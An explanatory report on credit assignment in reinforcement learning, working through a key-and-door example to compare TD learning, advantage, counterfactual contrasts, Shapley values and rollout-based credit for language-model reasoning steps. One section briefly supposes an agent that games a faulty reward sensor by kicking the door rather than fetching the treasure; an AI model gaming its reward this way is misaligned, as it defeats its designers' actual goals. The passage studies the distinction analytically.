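# Credit assignment in learned agents: whether they attribute delayed outcomes to the right actions

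## What is the credit assignment problem?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely. The scores often come late. A chess program may be scored only when the game ends after sixty moves, and a language model that writes a long proof may get a single mark, right or wrong, after the last line. The credit assignment problem is to work out from such late scores which earlier actions brought them about. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Most of the difficulty comes from that limit, because with unlimited tries an agent could repeat every choice in every situation and compare the average results.

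### A key, some apples and a door

An agent starts in a room with a key in it, which it may pick up or leave. It then spends a while in a second room collecting apples, which are worth nothing, and finally reaches a door. If it has the key, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Without the key the probability is 0.1, because the door occasionally stands open. There is no other reward. (Researchers use a relative of this task, called Key-to-Door, as a benchmark.)

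An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In the systems this report covers, a neural network computes the policy, turning the agent's observations into a probability for each available action. Under its policy, the agent in this example takes the key half the time. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the trajectory, so here it is either 1 or 0.

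The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent goes on with its current policy. At the start that is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The value is 0.80 once the agent has the key and 0.10 if it has walked past the key. Neither value changes in the apple room, because nothing the agent does there affects its chances at the door.

Advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Taking the key has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.45 = +0.35, leaving it has −0.35, and every action in the apple room has an advantage of zero. Another measure compares taking the key directly with leaving it, which gives a difference of 0.70. Researchers disagree about which measure of this kind to call credit. Here, credit means advantage.

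The agent does not know these values, so it has to estimate them. Many training methods train a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, only to estimate value. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, explains that a critic is needed because a reward generally reflects everything the agent has done so far, while a critic can learn to provide an immediate evaluation at each step. This evaluation is usually the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward just received plus the new value estimate minus the previous value estimate. It is positive when things turn out better than the critic last estimated.

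Suppose the critic's estimates are exact. A run in which the agent takes the key and succeeds then produces a TD error of 0 + 0.80 − 0.45 = +0.35 when the agent picks up the key. Through the apples the error is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. At the door it is 1 + 0 − 0.80 = +0.20, because success was likely and still not certain. There are four kinds of run:

| Run | Share of runs | TD error at the key | Through the apples | At the door | Return minus starting value |
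|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, reward | 40% | +0.35 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.55 |
| Key, no reward | 10% | +0.35 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.45 |
| No key, reward | 5% | −0.35 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| No key, no reward | 45% | −0.35 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.45 |

In each row, the TD errors add up to the last column, so they divide the overall surprise among the steps at which the expected return changed. With an exact critic, the error at the key equals the advantage of the agent's action there, regardless of what happens later at the door.

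### Why delay makes learning hard

When fifty steps of apple-collecting separate the key from the door, the reward does not show which earlier actions mattered. The simplest response is to strengthen all of them after a success and weaken all of them after a failure. This eventually works because irrelevant actions are as common in failures as in successes, so their updates cancel out on average. They do not cancel within a single run, however. Even if the algorithm first subtracts the value of the current state from the return, each apple action in a run with the key gets an update of +0.20 four times in five and −0.80 the fifth time. These updates have a mean of zero, but their standard deviation is 0.4, which is larger than the +0.35 that picking up the key should get, and there are fifty of them for every informative update.

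Chance at the door can also mislead the agent. Out of 100 runs about 45 succeed, and in 5 of those the agent never had the key, so one success in nine wrongly suggests that the key is unnecessary. The key's effect is much harder to detect if other rewards are added to the same total. In the task as described, an experimenter comparing average returns with and without the key would need about 2 runs of each kind before the true gap of 0.70 was twice its standard error. If the apples gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 5 per run, the same comparison would take about 410 runs of each kind, even though the key matters exactly as much. Pignatelli and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as environments approach real-world scale, because any single action then affects a smaller part of the outcome.

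Discounting, which is a design choice, makes credit assignment harder. Most algorithms multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by γ to the power *k*, where γ is slightly below 1, so nearer rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, the key's contribution of 0.70 shrinks to about 0.26 if the door is 100 steps away, and to less than 0.005 if it is 500 steps away. At 500 steps, even an agent that has learned its discounted values perfectly would have almost no reason to get the key, and a small error in the critic is enough to hide the difference.

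### Learning from the end, from the next step, and in between

Monte Carlo learning waits until the trajectory ends, then compares each earlier estimate with the return that followed. Applied to the policy, it pushes each action up or down by the return minus the value of the state in which the agent acted. Taking the key gets +0.55 after a success and −0.45 after a failure, which averages to 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 0.45 = +0.35, the correct advantage. The method doesn't need an accurate critic for this, because an error in the state's value would shift the pushes for taking and leaving the key by the same amount, and the gap between them would still average 0.70. However, the individual pushes are noisy. If the agent leaves the key behind and succeeds by luck, leaving it gets +0.55.

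One-step TD learning does not wait. After each step it moves the estimate for the previous state, V(s), a little towards the reward *r* plus the estimate for the next state, V(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ],

where α is a small step size and the bracket is the TD error. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrates the idea with a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day of the week. If the chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its predictions for days like Monday straight away, whereas the conventional method waits for Saturday and may then move them either way. An actor–critic method uses the same error to adjust the policy as well, and neuroscientists have noticed a resemblance between it and the firing of dopamine neurons.

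Learning from an estimate can work better than learning from the actual outcome, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches it from a new position and happens to win. Learning from the outcome would rate the new position as winning on the basis of one game, while TD learning would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position. The same applies to the lucky run without the key. One-step TD correctly assigns −0.35 to leaving the key and assigns +0.90 to the door, where the good luck occurred.

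That result depends heavily on the critic. If the critic's input does not show whether the agent is carrying the key, its best estimate in the apple room is 0.45 in every case. That is also the value at the start, so the TD error at the key is zero whichever way the agent chose, and one-step learning never credits the key. Monte Carlo learning would still credit it, but slowly. Even a critic with the right inputs has to learn its estimates. If they all start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last state before the door. The next run with the key can pass some of that change one state further back. With fifty states in between, it takes about fifty such runs for the change to reach the moment after the pickup.

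Eligibility traces are a compromise between these two methods. The algorithm keeps a fading record of the states it has recently visited and uses each new TD error to update all of them, in proportion to how much of their trace remains. In TD(λ), the version Sutton analyses, an error changes a prediction made *k* steps earlier with weight λ to the power *k*, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD. Setting λ = 1 removes the fading, and Sutton proves that for predictions linear in the inputs, the total change over a sequence is then the same as in learning from the final outcome, but the algorithm can compute it step by step without storing every earlier prediction. Intermediate settings pass information back faster than one-step TD and with less noise than the full return, but they favour recent events. With λ = 0.9, an error at the door changes a prediction made fifty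 steps earlier with a weight of about 0.005; with λ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.6. The trace contains no information about causes, and it favours the last apple over the key only because the apple came later.

### From Minsky to Sutton

In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the problem of how a program that wins a game of chess or checkers should divide the credit among the vast number of internal decisions it made. He thought that giving each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were nearly independent, and that programs with such independent decisions were weak problem-solvers. He gave the example of R. M. Friedberg's machine, which tried to write short computer programs by rewarding individual instructions whenever the whole program worked. It managed some very simple tasks but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky blamed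 the way it assigned credit, because an instruction is useful only as part of a group and it makes little sense to reward it individually. He agreed with Allen Newell that a win or loss alone holds too little information to learn from, and that a learner should break the task into subgoals and reward those.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already used a different remedy. It compared its evaluations of successive positions, so it could learn from every move. Sutton calls it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference (TD) method. Few people followed it up for more than a decade. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. One component held the policy, and the other, an early critic, learned to turn the rare failure signal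 into moment-to-moment evaluations. Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, explored that design systematically. His 1988 paper separated the prediction method from the control task and proved that the method converges in special cases.

### Which action and which weight

The "temporal" in the thesis title marks a distinction. Temporal credit assignment asks which action in a sequence deserves the credit. Structural credit assignment asks which parts of the agent produced that action; Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, describes those parts as component structures or internal decisions, and in a neural network they come down to millions or billions of adjustable weights. Both questions appear in the basic update for a policy network, which changes each weight *w* by

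Δw = α × (estimated advantage of action *a*) × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. The estimated advantage is the temporal part, a single number for the whole action. The derivative is the structural part: it measures how far a small change in that weight would have made the action more likely.

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the derivative exactly. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as turning global feedback into local feedback in a theoretically sound way. Nothing comparable settles the temporal part. If the advantage estimate wrongly gives +0.55 to leaving the key, backpropagation will distribute that mistake over the weights with perfect accuracy. (The word "structural" has another use in work on teams of agents, where Agogino,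 in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, means by it the contribution of a particular agent to a common task.)

### Where credit can be right or wrong

Crediting the right action can mean several things, and an agent may get one right and another wrong. One is the training update, which encourages or discourages each action. This update can be wrong in a single run but right on average, as in Monte Carlo learning. The finished agent retains only the update's effect on its weights, so examining the update itself requires access to the training.

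If the agent has a critic, the critic's estimates are easier to inspect. They should change at the right step and by the right amount. Average accuracy is too weak a test, because a critic that gives 0.45 to every state in the example has no average error but contains no information about the key.

Perfectly correct updates could produce trained networks that represent different things. Two agents might both pick up the key every time. One has an internal quantity that tracks how well it can expect to do at the door, and this quantity rises when it picks up the key. The other has only a connection from seeing a key to taking it, and nothing in it refers to the door. As long as the task stays the same, we can't distinguish the two agents by their behaviour.

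We can also ask a language model which action made a run succeed. It may well name picking up the key, but it could give that answer without using anything in the run, because the text it learned from often describes keys opening doors. One check is to change the odds so that the door gives a reward with probability 0.45 whether or not the agent has the key, show the model enough runs to make this clear, and ask again.

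## What counts as crediting the right action?

To decide whether an agent has credited the right action, we need to know how much credit each action deserves, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate this. Pignatelli and colleagues collected the descriptions of credit that researchers have given since Minsky. Most refer to the contribution of past actions to a later outcome, but the formulas differ. Some papers define an action's credit as the return expected after it, some use advantage, and some measure how far the action shifts the whole distribution of possible returns.

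Pignatelli and colleagues don't choose between these formulas. They propose a common form for them instead, which they call an assignment. An assignment is a function that takes a context, an action and a goal, and gives a measure of the action's influence:

influence = K(context, action, goal).

The context must include something about the present, such as the current state. It may also include the past, the policy the agent will follow afterwards, or a whole finished trajectory if we judge the action in hindsight. The goal is the outcome we care about, which is usually the return but could be reaching a particular place. The credit assignment problem is then to learn a chosen K from experience, so an agent's estimate of credit can be right or wrong only relative to some K. Two researchers using different measures could disagree about whether the same agent had made an error, even if both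 calculated correctly.

### When only the first action matters

Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only its first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. Any policy that gets the first choice right is optimal, whatever it does next. Both actions are therefore optimal at every later step, and neither deserves special credit.

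Suppose the agent chooses at random and happens to start with the right action. Success is then certain, so the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, is 1 for that action and for every later one. Action values therefore can't distinguish the decisive action from the later ones. Subtracting the value of the state in which the agent acted gives the advantage, which is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the first action and 1 − 1 = 0 for the later ones.

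The same thing happens with the key and the door. Taking the key has an action value of 0.80, and so does every step among the apples once the agent has the key. Ferret (2022) points out in *On Actions that Matter* that a value function estimates future return, whereas credit concerns how much earlier actions contributed to an outcome.

### An agent that nearly always takes the key

Advantage has a weakness of its own, which appears once the agent has learned the task. Suppose it now takes the key 99% of the time. The value before the choice rises to

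0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.793,

so the advantage of taking the key falls to 0.80 − 0.793 = 0.007. The key is exactly as useful as before.

A counterfactual contrast avoids this. It is the expected difference in return between the action taken and a stated alternative, from the same starting point:

contrast = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

With leaving the key as the alternative, the contrast is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, however often the agent takes it.

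| How often the agent takes the key | Value before the choice | Advantage of taking it | Advantage of leaving it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.450 | +0.350 | −0.350 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 0.730 | +0.070 | −0.630 | 0.700 |
| 99% | 0.793 | +0.007 | −0.693 | 0.700 |

Advantage compares an action with whatever the agent usually does. As taking the key becomes usual, advantage comes closer to comparing that action with itself.

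The critic's estimate may barely move when an expert agent picks up the key even if the critic has learned the key's importance, since a perfect critic's estimate would rise by only 0.007. Anyone inspecting the agent would learn more from the one run in a hundred in which it walks past the key, where a perfect critic's estimate would drop by 0.693. Ferret describes a similar problem with a hindsight measure that compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it took it in runs that ended the same way. If an action is necessary and sufficient for success and the agent almost always takes it, its score on this measure is close to 0, but Ferret thinks it should be close to 1.

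But the contrast depends on the alternative. If the room also held a crowbar that opened the door with probability 0.75, and the agent could carry only one thing, taking the key would be worth 0.70 more than taking nothing but only 0.05 more than taking the crowbar. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, lists other choices that change the quantity: what the agent does afterwards, how far ahead we look, how we score the result and how we treat chance. Zhang argues that researchers should state these choices instead of reporting a single unspecified number called credit.

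### A good action followed by bad luck

The agent that takes the key half the time will, in 10% of its runs, take the key and get nothing. Did it make a mistake? Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with a simpler case, in which two people pick lottery numbers and one of them wins. Their choices were equally good, and the winner was lucky. To separate skill from luck over a longer sequence, Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness in the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, called nature, which has advantages of its own. Without discounting, the return then splits exactly:

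return = value at the start + the agent's advantages + nature's advantages.

In the unlucky run, this is 0 = 0.45 + 0.35 − 0.80. Taking the key keeps its advantage of +0.35, and the door accounts for the −0.80.

The TD errors of an exact critic give the same split here, but only because picking up the key always works. Suppose the key slips out of the agent's grip one time in ten and is lost. Reaching for it is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. The value before the choice is 0.415, so the advantage of reaching is +0.315. When the key slips, the value drops to 0.10 and the TD error is 0.10 − 0.415 = −0.315. So even an exact critic can give a negative error for the right action. Pan and Schölkopf's method would divide that error into +0.315 for the agent's choice and −0.63 for the slip.

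We might instead want to know what effect the key had in this particular run. This is harder because we have to assume something about how random events would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that whether the door opens depends on a random number between 0 and 1, and that the number would be the same with or without the key. The door opens for an agent with the key if the number is below 0.8, and for an agent without it if the number is below 0.1. If the agent had the key and failed, the number was at least 0.8, so taking the key made no difference in that run because the agent would have failed without it too.

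We could also assume that the door would have picked a fresh number. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) makes this kind of assumption whenever the alternative action leads to a different state. The agent would then have had a 10% chance without the key, and taking the key carried a penalty of 0.1. For successful runs with the key, taking it gets credit of 0.9 under this assumption and 0.875 under the earlier one. Averaged over all runs in which the agent takes the key, both give 0.70, so the expected contrast does not depend on which we choose. We cannot use data from the environment to find out which assumption is true, because the agent never meets the same door at the same moment both with and without the key. Credit for a single run therefore depends partly on a modelling choice.

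A bad action can also lead to a good outcome by luck. Ferret describes a variant of Key-to-Door in which opening the door gives a random reward that is negative on average, so the best policy is to leave the door shut. An agent that always opens the door will sometimes win. Picking up the key deserves credit for that win, because the agent couldn't have won without it, but encouraging the agent to pick it up again would be a mistake. According to Ferret, credit identifies the actions responsible for an outcome, and the learning algorithm must then account for how likely that outcome was. Advantage does both at once because it is already an average over outcomes.

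### When two actions share the credit

The measures disagree most when actions work in combination. Suppose an agent takes two keys and the door then opens for certain. In one version of the task, either key opens the door. In another, the door has two locks and each key fits only one of them. In both versions, the reward is always zero if the agent lacks the keys it needs.

If an agent has two keys and either one opens the door, dropping one changes nothing, so each key has a contrast of 0 when we hold the other fixed. Neither key seems to have mattered, although the agent would have failed with neither. If the door has two locks and needs both keys, dropping either one loses the whole reward, so each key has a contrast of 1 and the two contrasts add up to twice the reward the agent received.

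The Shapley value is a way to divide a total among contributors. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, and Li and colleagues apply it to an agent's actions. The recipe is to add the actions one at a time, note how much each one raises the expected return when it joins the others, and average over every possible order. For the door with two locks:

- If key A comes first, it adds 0 and key B then adds 1.
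- If key B comes first, it adds 0 and key A then adds 1.

Each key gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. If either key alone is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each key again averages 0.5.

| | Either key is enough | The door has two locks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from dropping one key and keeping the other | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of taking the first key, then the second | +0.25, then 0 | +0.25, then +0.50 |
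| Shapley value of each key | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For an agent that takes each key half the time, the advantage of taking a key depends on the order in which the agent acts. When either key opens the door, taking the second has zero advantage because the first already guarantees success. When the door has two locks and needs both keys, taking the second has a larger advantage than taking the first, because once the agent has the first key, success depends only on whether it takes the second.

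Shapley values add up to the difference in expected reward between taking all the actions and taking none, so they never count the same reward twice. They can differ from one action to another. Suppose the chance of reward is 0.80 with the key alone, 1.00 if the agent also oils the lock, and 0.10 without the key, whether or not the lock is oiled. The key adds 0.70 without the oil and 0.90 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.80. The oil adds nothing without the key and 0.20 with it, so its value is 0.10.

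However, a Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if the agent skipped the action. Each key scores 0.5 in both versions of the task, but losing one makes the agent fail in only one of them. A designer dividing up a reward for training has a good reason to use Shapley values. Someone who wants to know whether an action was necessary should use a contrast.

The calculation also needs a definition of "not taking" an action, since an agent has to do something at each step. Li and colleagues replace the action with one from a baseline policy, and show that two baselines can give very different credit for the same run, both correct. In their test, an agent on a small grid has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. Against a baseline that acts at random, all 13 steps get nearly equal credit because each has to be right, though the credit tapers off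 after the door opens, when a random agent is increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. The other baseline heads for the goal by the shortest path and ignores walls. Against it, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong share the credit equally.

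### Actions that depend on what comes later

Pignatelli and colleagues observe that picking up a key means little if the agent doesn't go on to open the door. We can add this to the original example by requiring the agent to turn the key in the lock, which it does with probability *q*. The contrast between taking the key and leaving it is then 0.70 × *q*. This is zero for a beginner that never turns the key, so a critic that shows no rise at the pickup is accurate for that agent. As the agent learns to turn the key, the credit for picking it up grows, even though the pickup is the same action.

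Li and colleagues use a similar task to criticise advantage. The agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the "skill" branch, its last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, the reward depends on a coin toss. If the agent acts at random, it succeeds half the time on either branch, so choosing skill has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit in a successful run on the skill branch than in one on the luck branch. They object that advantage cannot account for what an action could achieve if the agent chose differently at other steps.

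An action can be worth more to a better agent than to the current one. Once the agent has learned the right last action, the skill branch is worth 1 and the luck branch is still worth 0.5, a difference of 0.5. This difference would be useful to a designer looking for skills the agent has yet to learn. But a critic trained to estimate value under the current policy should be judged against the difference under that policy, which is zero.

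### Correct credit for the wrong reward

An agent can do something its designer never wanted without making any error about credit. Suppose the designer wants the treasure behind the door, but the reward comes from a sensor that gives 1 whenever the door shakes. The agent learns to ignore the key and kick the door. This is correct for the reward it received in training, because kicking earns 1 with or without the key, so taking the key has a contrast of zero. For the designer's goal, kicking the door is useless. Pignatelli and colleagues make the goal an input to the assignment, so we can write the two cases with the same context and action and change only the goal.

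By contrast, an agent makes a credit error if it keeps gathering apples because an apple came just before most of its rewards. If gathering them takes time it could have spent reaching more doors, the agent loses reward by its designer's own scoring. To tell the two problems apart, we have to measure the action's effect on the training reward and, separately, on what the designer wanted. Better credit assignment would help the agent that gathers apples, but it would only teach the other agent to kick the door sooner.

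Discounting can look like a credit error in the same way. If the door is hundreds of steps away, an agent that ignores the key may have estimated its discounted return accurately. In that case, the designer is at fault for discounting so heavily.

### Acting well without knowing the credit

To choose between taking the key and leaving it, an agent only has to rank the two actions. If their true values are 0.80 and 0.10 but the agent estimates 0.30 and 0.20, both estimates and the difference between them are wrong, yet it will act as it would with the true values. More broadly, Pignatelli and colleagues point out that an agent can act optimally once it has found a single optimal trajectory. It can repeat that trajectory without learning what the alternatives would have brought. They add that common algorithms tend to stop exploring after finding a few good trajectories, which leaves the estimates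 for other actions inaccurate. These errors directly affect estimates of advantage, because advantage compares each action with the others.

Zhang notes that several training methods for language models give the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If the final answer is correct, a useless step in the reasoning is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter trajectories. It becomes less informative when a model takes dozens of turns, because one bad decision on the third turn can lead to the same penalty for all the good ones that follow.

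Accurate credit becomes more useful when the task changes. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that different tasks in the same world share causes, so what an agent learns about credit in one can help it in another. If the designer moves the reward to a second room with its own lock, an agent that has learned what keys do can use that knowledge there, while one that has only learned to pick up the first key has to learn the new task from scratch.

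## How can an action's true credit be measured?

The most direct way to find out what an action contributed is to go back and try something else. If we could return the agent to the moment before it took the key, we could make it leave the key behind and see how often it still got the reward. A single replay would tell us little, because the door opens partly by chance, so we need many replays of both choices. Each continuation from the chosen step is a rollout. The full procedure is:

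1. Run the agent and stop it at the step in question.
2. Save everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's memory and the hidden parts of the environment.
3. Restore that state, make the agent repeat the action it took, let it carry on to the end and record the return. Do this many times.
4. Do the same with a stated alternative.
5. Subtract the second average return from the first.

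The difference estimates the counterfactual contrast. Zhang gives a general formula for it, which in simplified notation is

contrast = E[ R(a) − R(a′) | state z, a′ ~ q, ρ ].

R(a) is the return after the actual action, R(a′) is the return after the alternative, and E is the average over everything that could happen in the two branches. Both branches start from the same state z, and the rule q picks the alternative. ρ covers the rest of the protocol: the policy the agent follows afterwards, how far ahead we count rewards, how we score the result, and whether the two branches share their random events.

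An experimenter has to state all of these. For instance, the key's contrast is 0.70 when the alternative is leaving the key and we count rewards up to the door. If we stop counting in the apple room, the contrast is zero. If the alternative is a fresh choice by the agent's own policy, the contrast equals the advantage.

### What a log cannot show

Zhang proves that this procedure gives an unbiased estimate if both branches start from the same full state and follow the same declared protocol. The estimate is then correct on average, however few rollouts we use. The experimenter sets the action in each branch, so the agent's reasons for choosing an action can't distort the comparison.

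Zhang adds that giving both branches the same random numbers may reduce the noise without changing the expected answer. When the apples gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 5, we needed about 410 runs of each kind to detect the key's effect. If both branches in a pair have the same apples and the agent collects them in the same way, the apple rewards cancel and about 2 pairs are enough.

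If we can't restore the state, we might try to work out credit from a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Zhang shows that we may not be able to tell from such a log even whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's action always matches it, and the reward is always 1. We can turn this example into two versions of the key task.

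In one version, the door is locked half the time. The agent can see through a window whether the door is locked, but the log does not record this. The agent takes the key only when the door is locked. In the other version, the door is never locked, but half the time a metal detector is on and stops anyone with a key. The agent can see the detector's light, which the log also omits, and takes the key only when the detector is off.

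| Hidden fact | What the agent does | Reward in the log | Reward if it had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | Takes the key | 1 | 0 |
| Door open | Leaves the key | 1 | 1 |
| Detector off | Takes the key | 1 | 1 |
| Detector on | Leaves the key | 1 | 0 |

Both versions produce the same log, in which the agent takes the key in half the runs and always succeeds. With the lock, taking the key instead of leaving it is worth 1 when the door is locked and 0 when it is open, so its average contrast is +0.5. With the detector, taking the key is worth 0 when the detector is off and −1 when it is on, so the average is −0.5. A longer log would not distinguish the versions, because it would still omit the last column.

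Zhang lists two further conditions for estimating credit from logs. Among runs that match on everything we condition on, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. Each action must also have some chance of occurring in those runs. Both versions of the task fail the first condition because the agent reacts to something the log leaves out. If we added the lock or the detector to the log, they would fail the second, because the agent never leaves the key when the door is locked and never takes it when the detector is on. Zhang ranks other evidence lower still, and treats a critic's estimates as stand-ins for credit until someone checks them against rollouts.

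### How many rollouts it takes

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. Suppose each rollout scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, and both branches succeed with a probability near *p*. With *n* rollouts per branch, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p) / n),

which is largest when *p* is 0.5.

| Rollouts per branch | Standard error of the difference at p = 0.5 | Difference equal to two standard errors |
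|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Even 800 rollouts per branch are barely enough to detect a difference of 0.05. If that is the true difference, the estimate will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, and an 80% chance requires about 1,600 rollouts per branch. Fewer are needed when the outcome is more predictable. Near a success rate of 0.95, about 150 rollouts per branch give a standard error of 0.025.

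The number of rollouts needed depends on what the estimate is for. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on mathematics problems using rollouts instead of a critic. Its default of 9 rollouts per step is far too few to judge any single step, but training can tolerate this because it averages over many steps. The models' accuracy improved as the number of rollouts per step rose from 1 to 3 and then 9. For a reference value of a single step, the paper uses 256 rollouts.

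### Restoring a language model

This is practical for Kazemnejad and colleagues partly because it is easy to return to an earlier point in a text. They cut the model's answer at the chosen step, feed the question and the text before the cut back in, and let the model continue. In most reinforcement learning environments, an experimenter can reset only to the beginning.

However, feeding the text back in does not restore exactly the same state. As a model writes, it caches intermediate results for every earlier token, and re-feeding the text makes the computer calculate them again. The mathematics is the same, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order depends on how many requests the computer is processing together and on whether it reads the tokens in bulk or produces them one at a time. When two possible next tokens are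 almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. Matteson compared the token the model had chosen with the best alternative at points where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, using 4 continuations of each in most settings. Matteson did this three times with the same random seeds, first resuming from the original cache, then resuming from it again, and finally clearing the cache and re-feeding the text. The second pass shows how much the estimates vary when the procedure stays the same.

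In the main setting, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit estimate at 33.8% of the tokens Matteson compared, counting a move to or from zero as a change. Resuming a second time changed it at 15.1%. Across six settings and three models, the rate of sign changes was 14 to 28 percentage points higher for re-feeding than for resuming again. Few of the changes were between positive and negative credit, and the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero. When Matteson switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the other requests, all three passes gave identical results.

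These percentages may make re-feeding look worse than it is. Because the passes share random seeds, perfect replay would reproduce the same continuations word for word. Once rounding changes one token, the rest of that continuation is effectively a new sample. With 4 continuations per branch, an estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.35 near even odds, so new samples alone would change the sign of many estimates. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a list of "critical tokens" chosen with so few samples, though not much reason to distrust an average over many tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 and compared the lists from different passes. The lists from the two passes that resumed from the cache had 84% of their combined tokens in common, compared with 68% for the original and re-fed passes.

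In some newer models, a cache recomputed from the text alone differs from the original by more than rounding error. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model in which each step also receives an internal state from the step before. The text does not include that state, so reading the text back in the ordinary way produces a different cache. Three or four passes over the text can closely approximate the original cache, though the paper checked this on only four answers averaging 420 tokens.

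### Which sentences change the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought before answering, and researchers have treated each sentence of it as an action. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 14 billion weights on 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect answer, which averaged 144 sentences across the problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it. If a rollout is on average half as long as the full answer, one set of 100 rollouts for every sentence takes about 30 million tokens per answer.

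When a model generates a new rollout from just before a sentence, it often begins by rephrasing that sentence, so the rollout shows little about the sentence's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the rollouts whose replacement sentence had a sufficiently different meaning. They then compared the final answers with and without the original sentence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work affected the final answers more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

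In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits, but the model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. Its chance of getting the right answer fell over several sentences, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That method misses sentence 13, because deciding on a calculation doesn't help until the model has carried it out.

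KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence helped or hurt, and it rises even when probability moves from one wrong answer to another. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) therefore measured advantage, the change in value across a step. They estimated the value at each point between steps by generating 50 rollouts and calculating how often the model reached the answer it had originally given. Each estimate serves as the value after one step and before the next, which roughly halves the number of rollouts needed.

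With 50 rollouts the standard error can reach 0.10, and testing hundreds of steps one by one would produce many false alarms. To avoid this, Du and colleagues assume that the value stays constant over a stretch of steps and then jumps. Their algorithm finds the jumps and pools the rollouts between them to estimate the value there. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1. In one geometry answer, a general remark about a possible mistake in the setup had no effect, but a later remark about a possible mistake in one point's coordinates raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Consequential steps made up only about 2% of the steps by a small model with extended thinking switched off.

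As with the agent that takes the key 99% of the time, a necessary step can have little or no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its reasoning. Comparing a step with a truly different one would solve this in principle, but the more reliably a model takes a step, the fewer rollouts there are without it. If 95 of 100 rollouts begin with an equivalent sentence, only 5 remain for the comparison, and if each has an even chance of success, their success rate has a standard error of 0.22.

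### When the model repairs the change

A model may also compensate for a step we remove, which can hide that step's contribution. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted or altered one step while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place. In the vast majority of cases, the change had no meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

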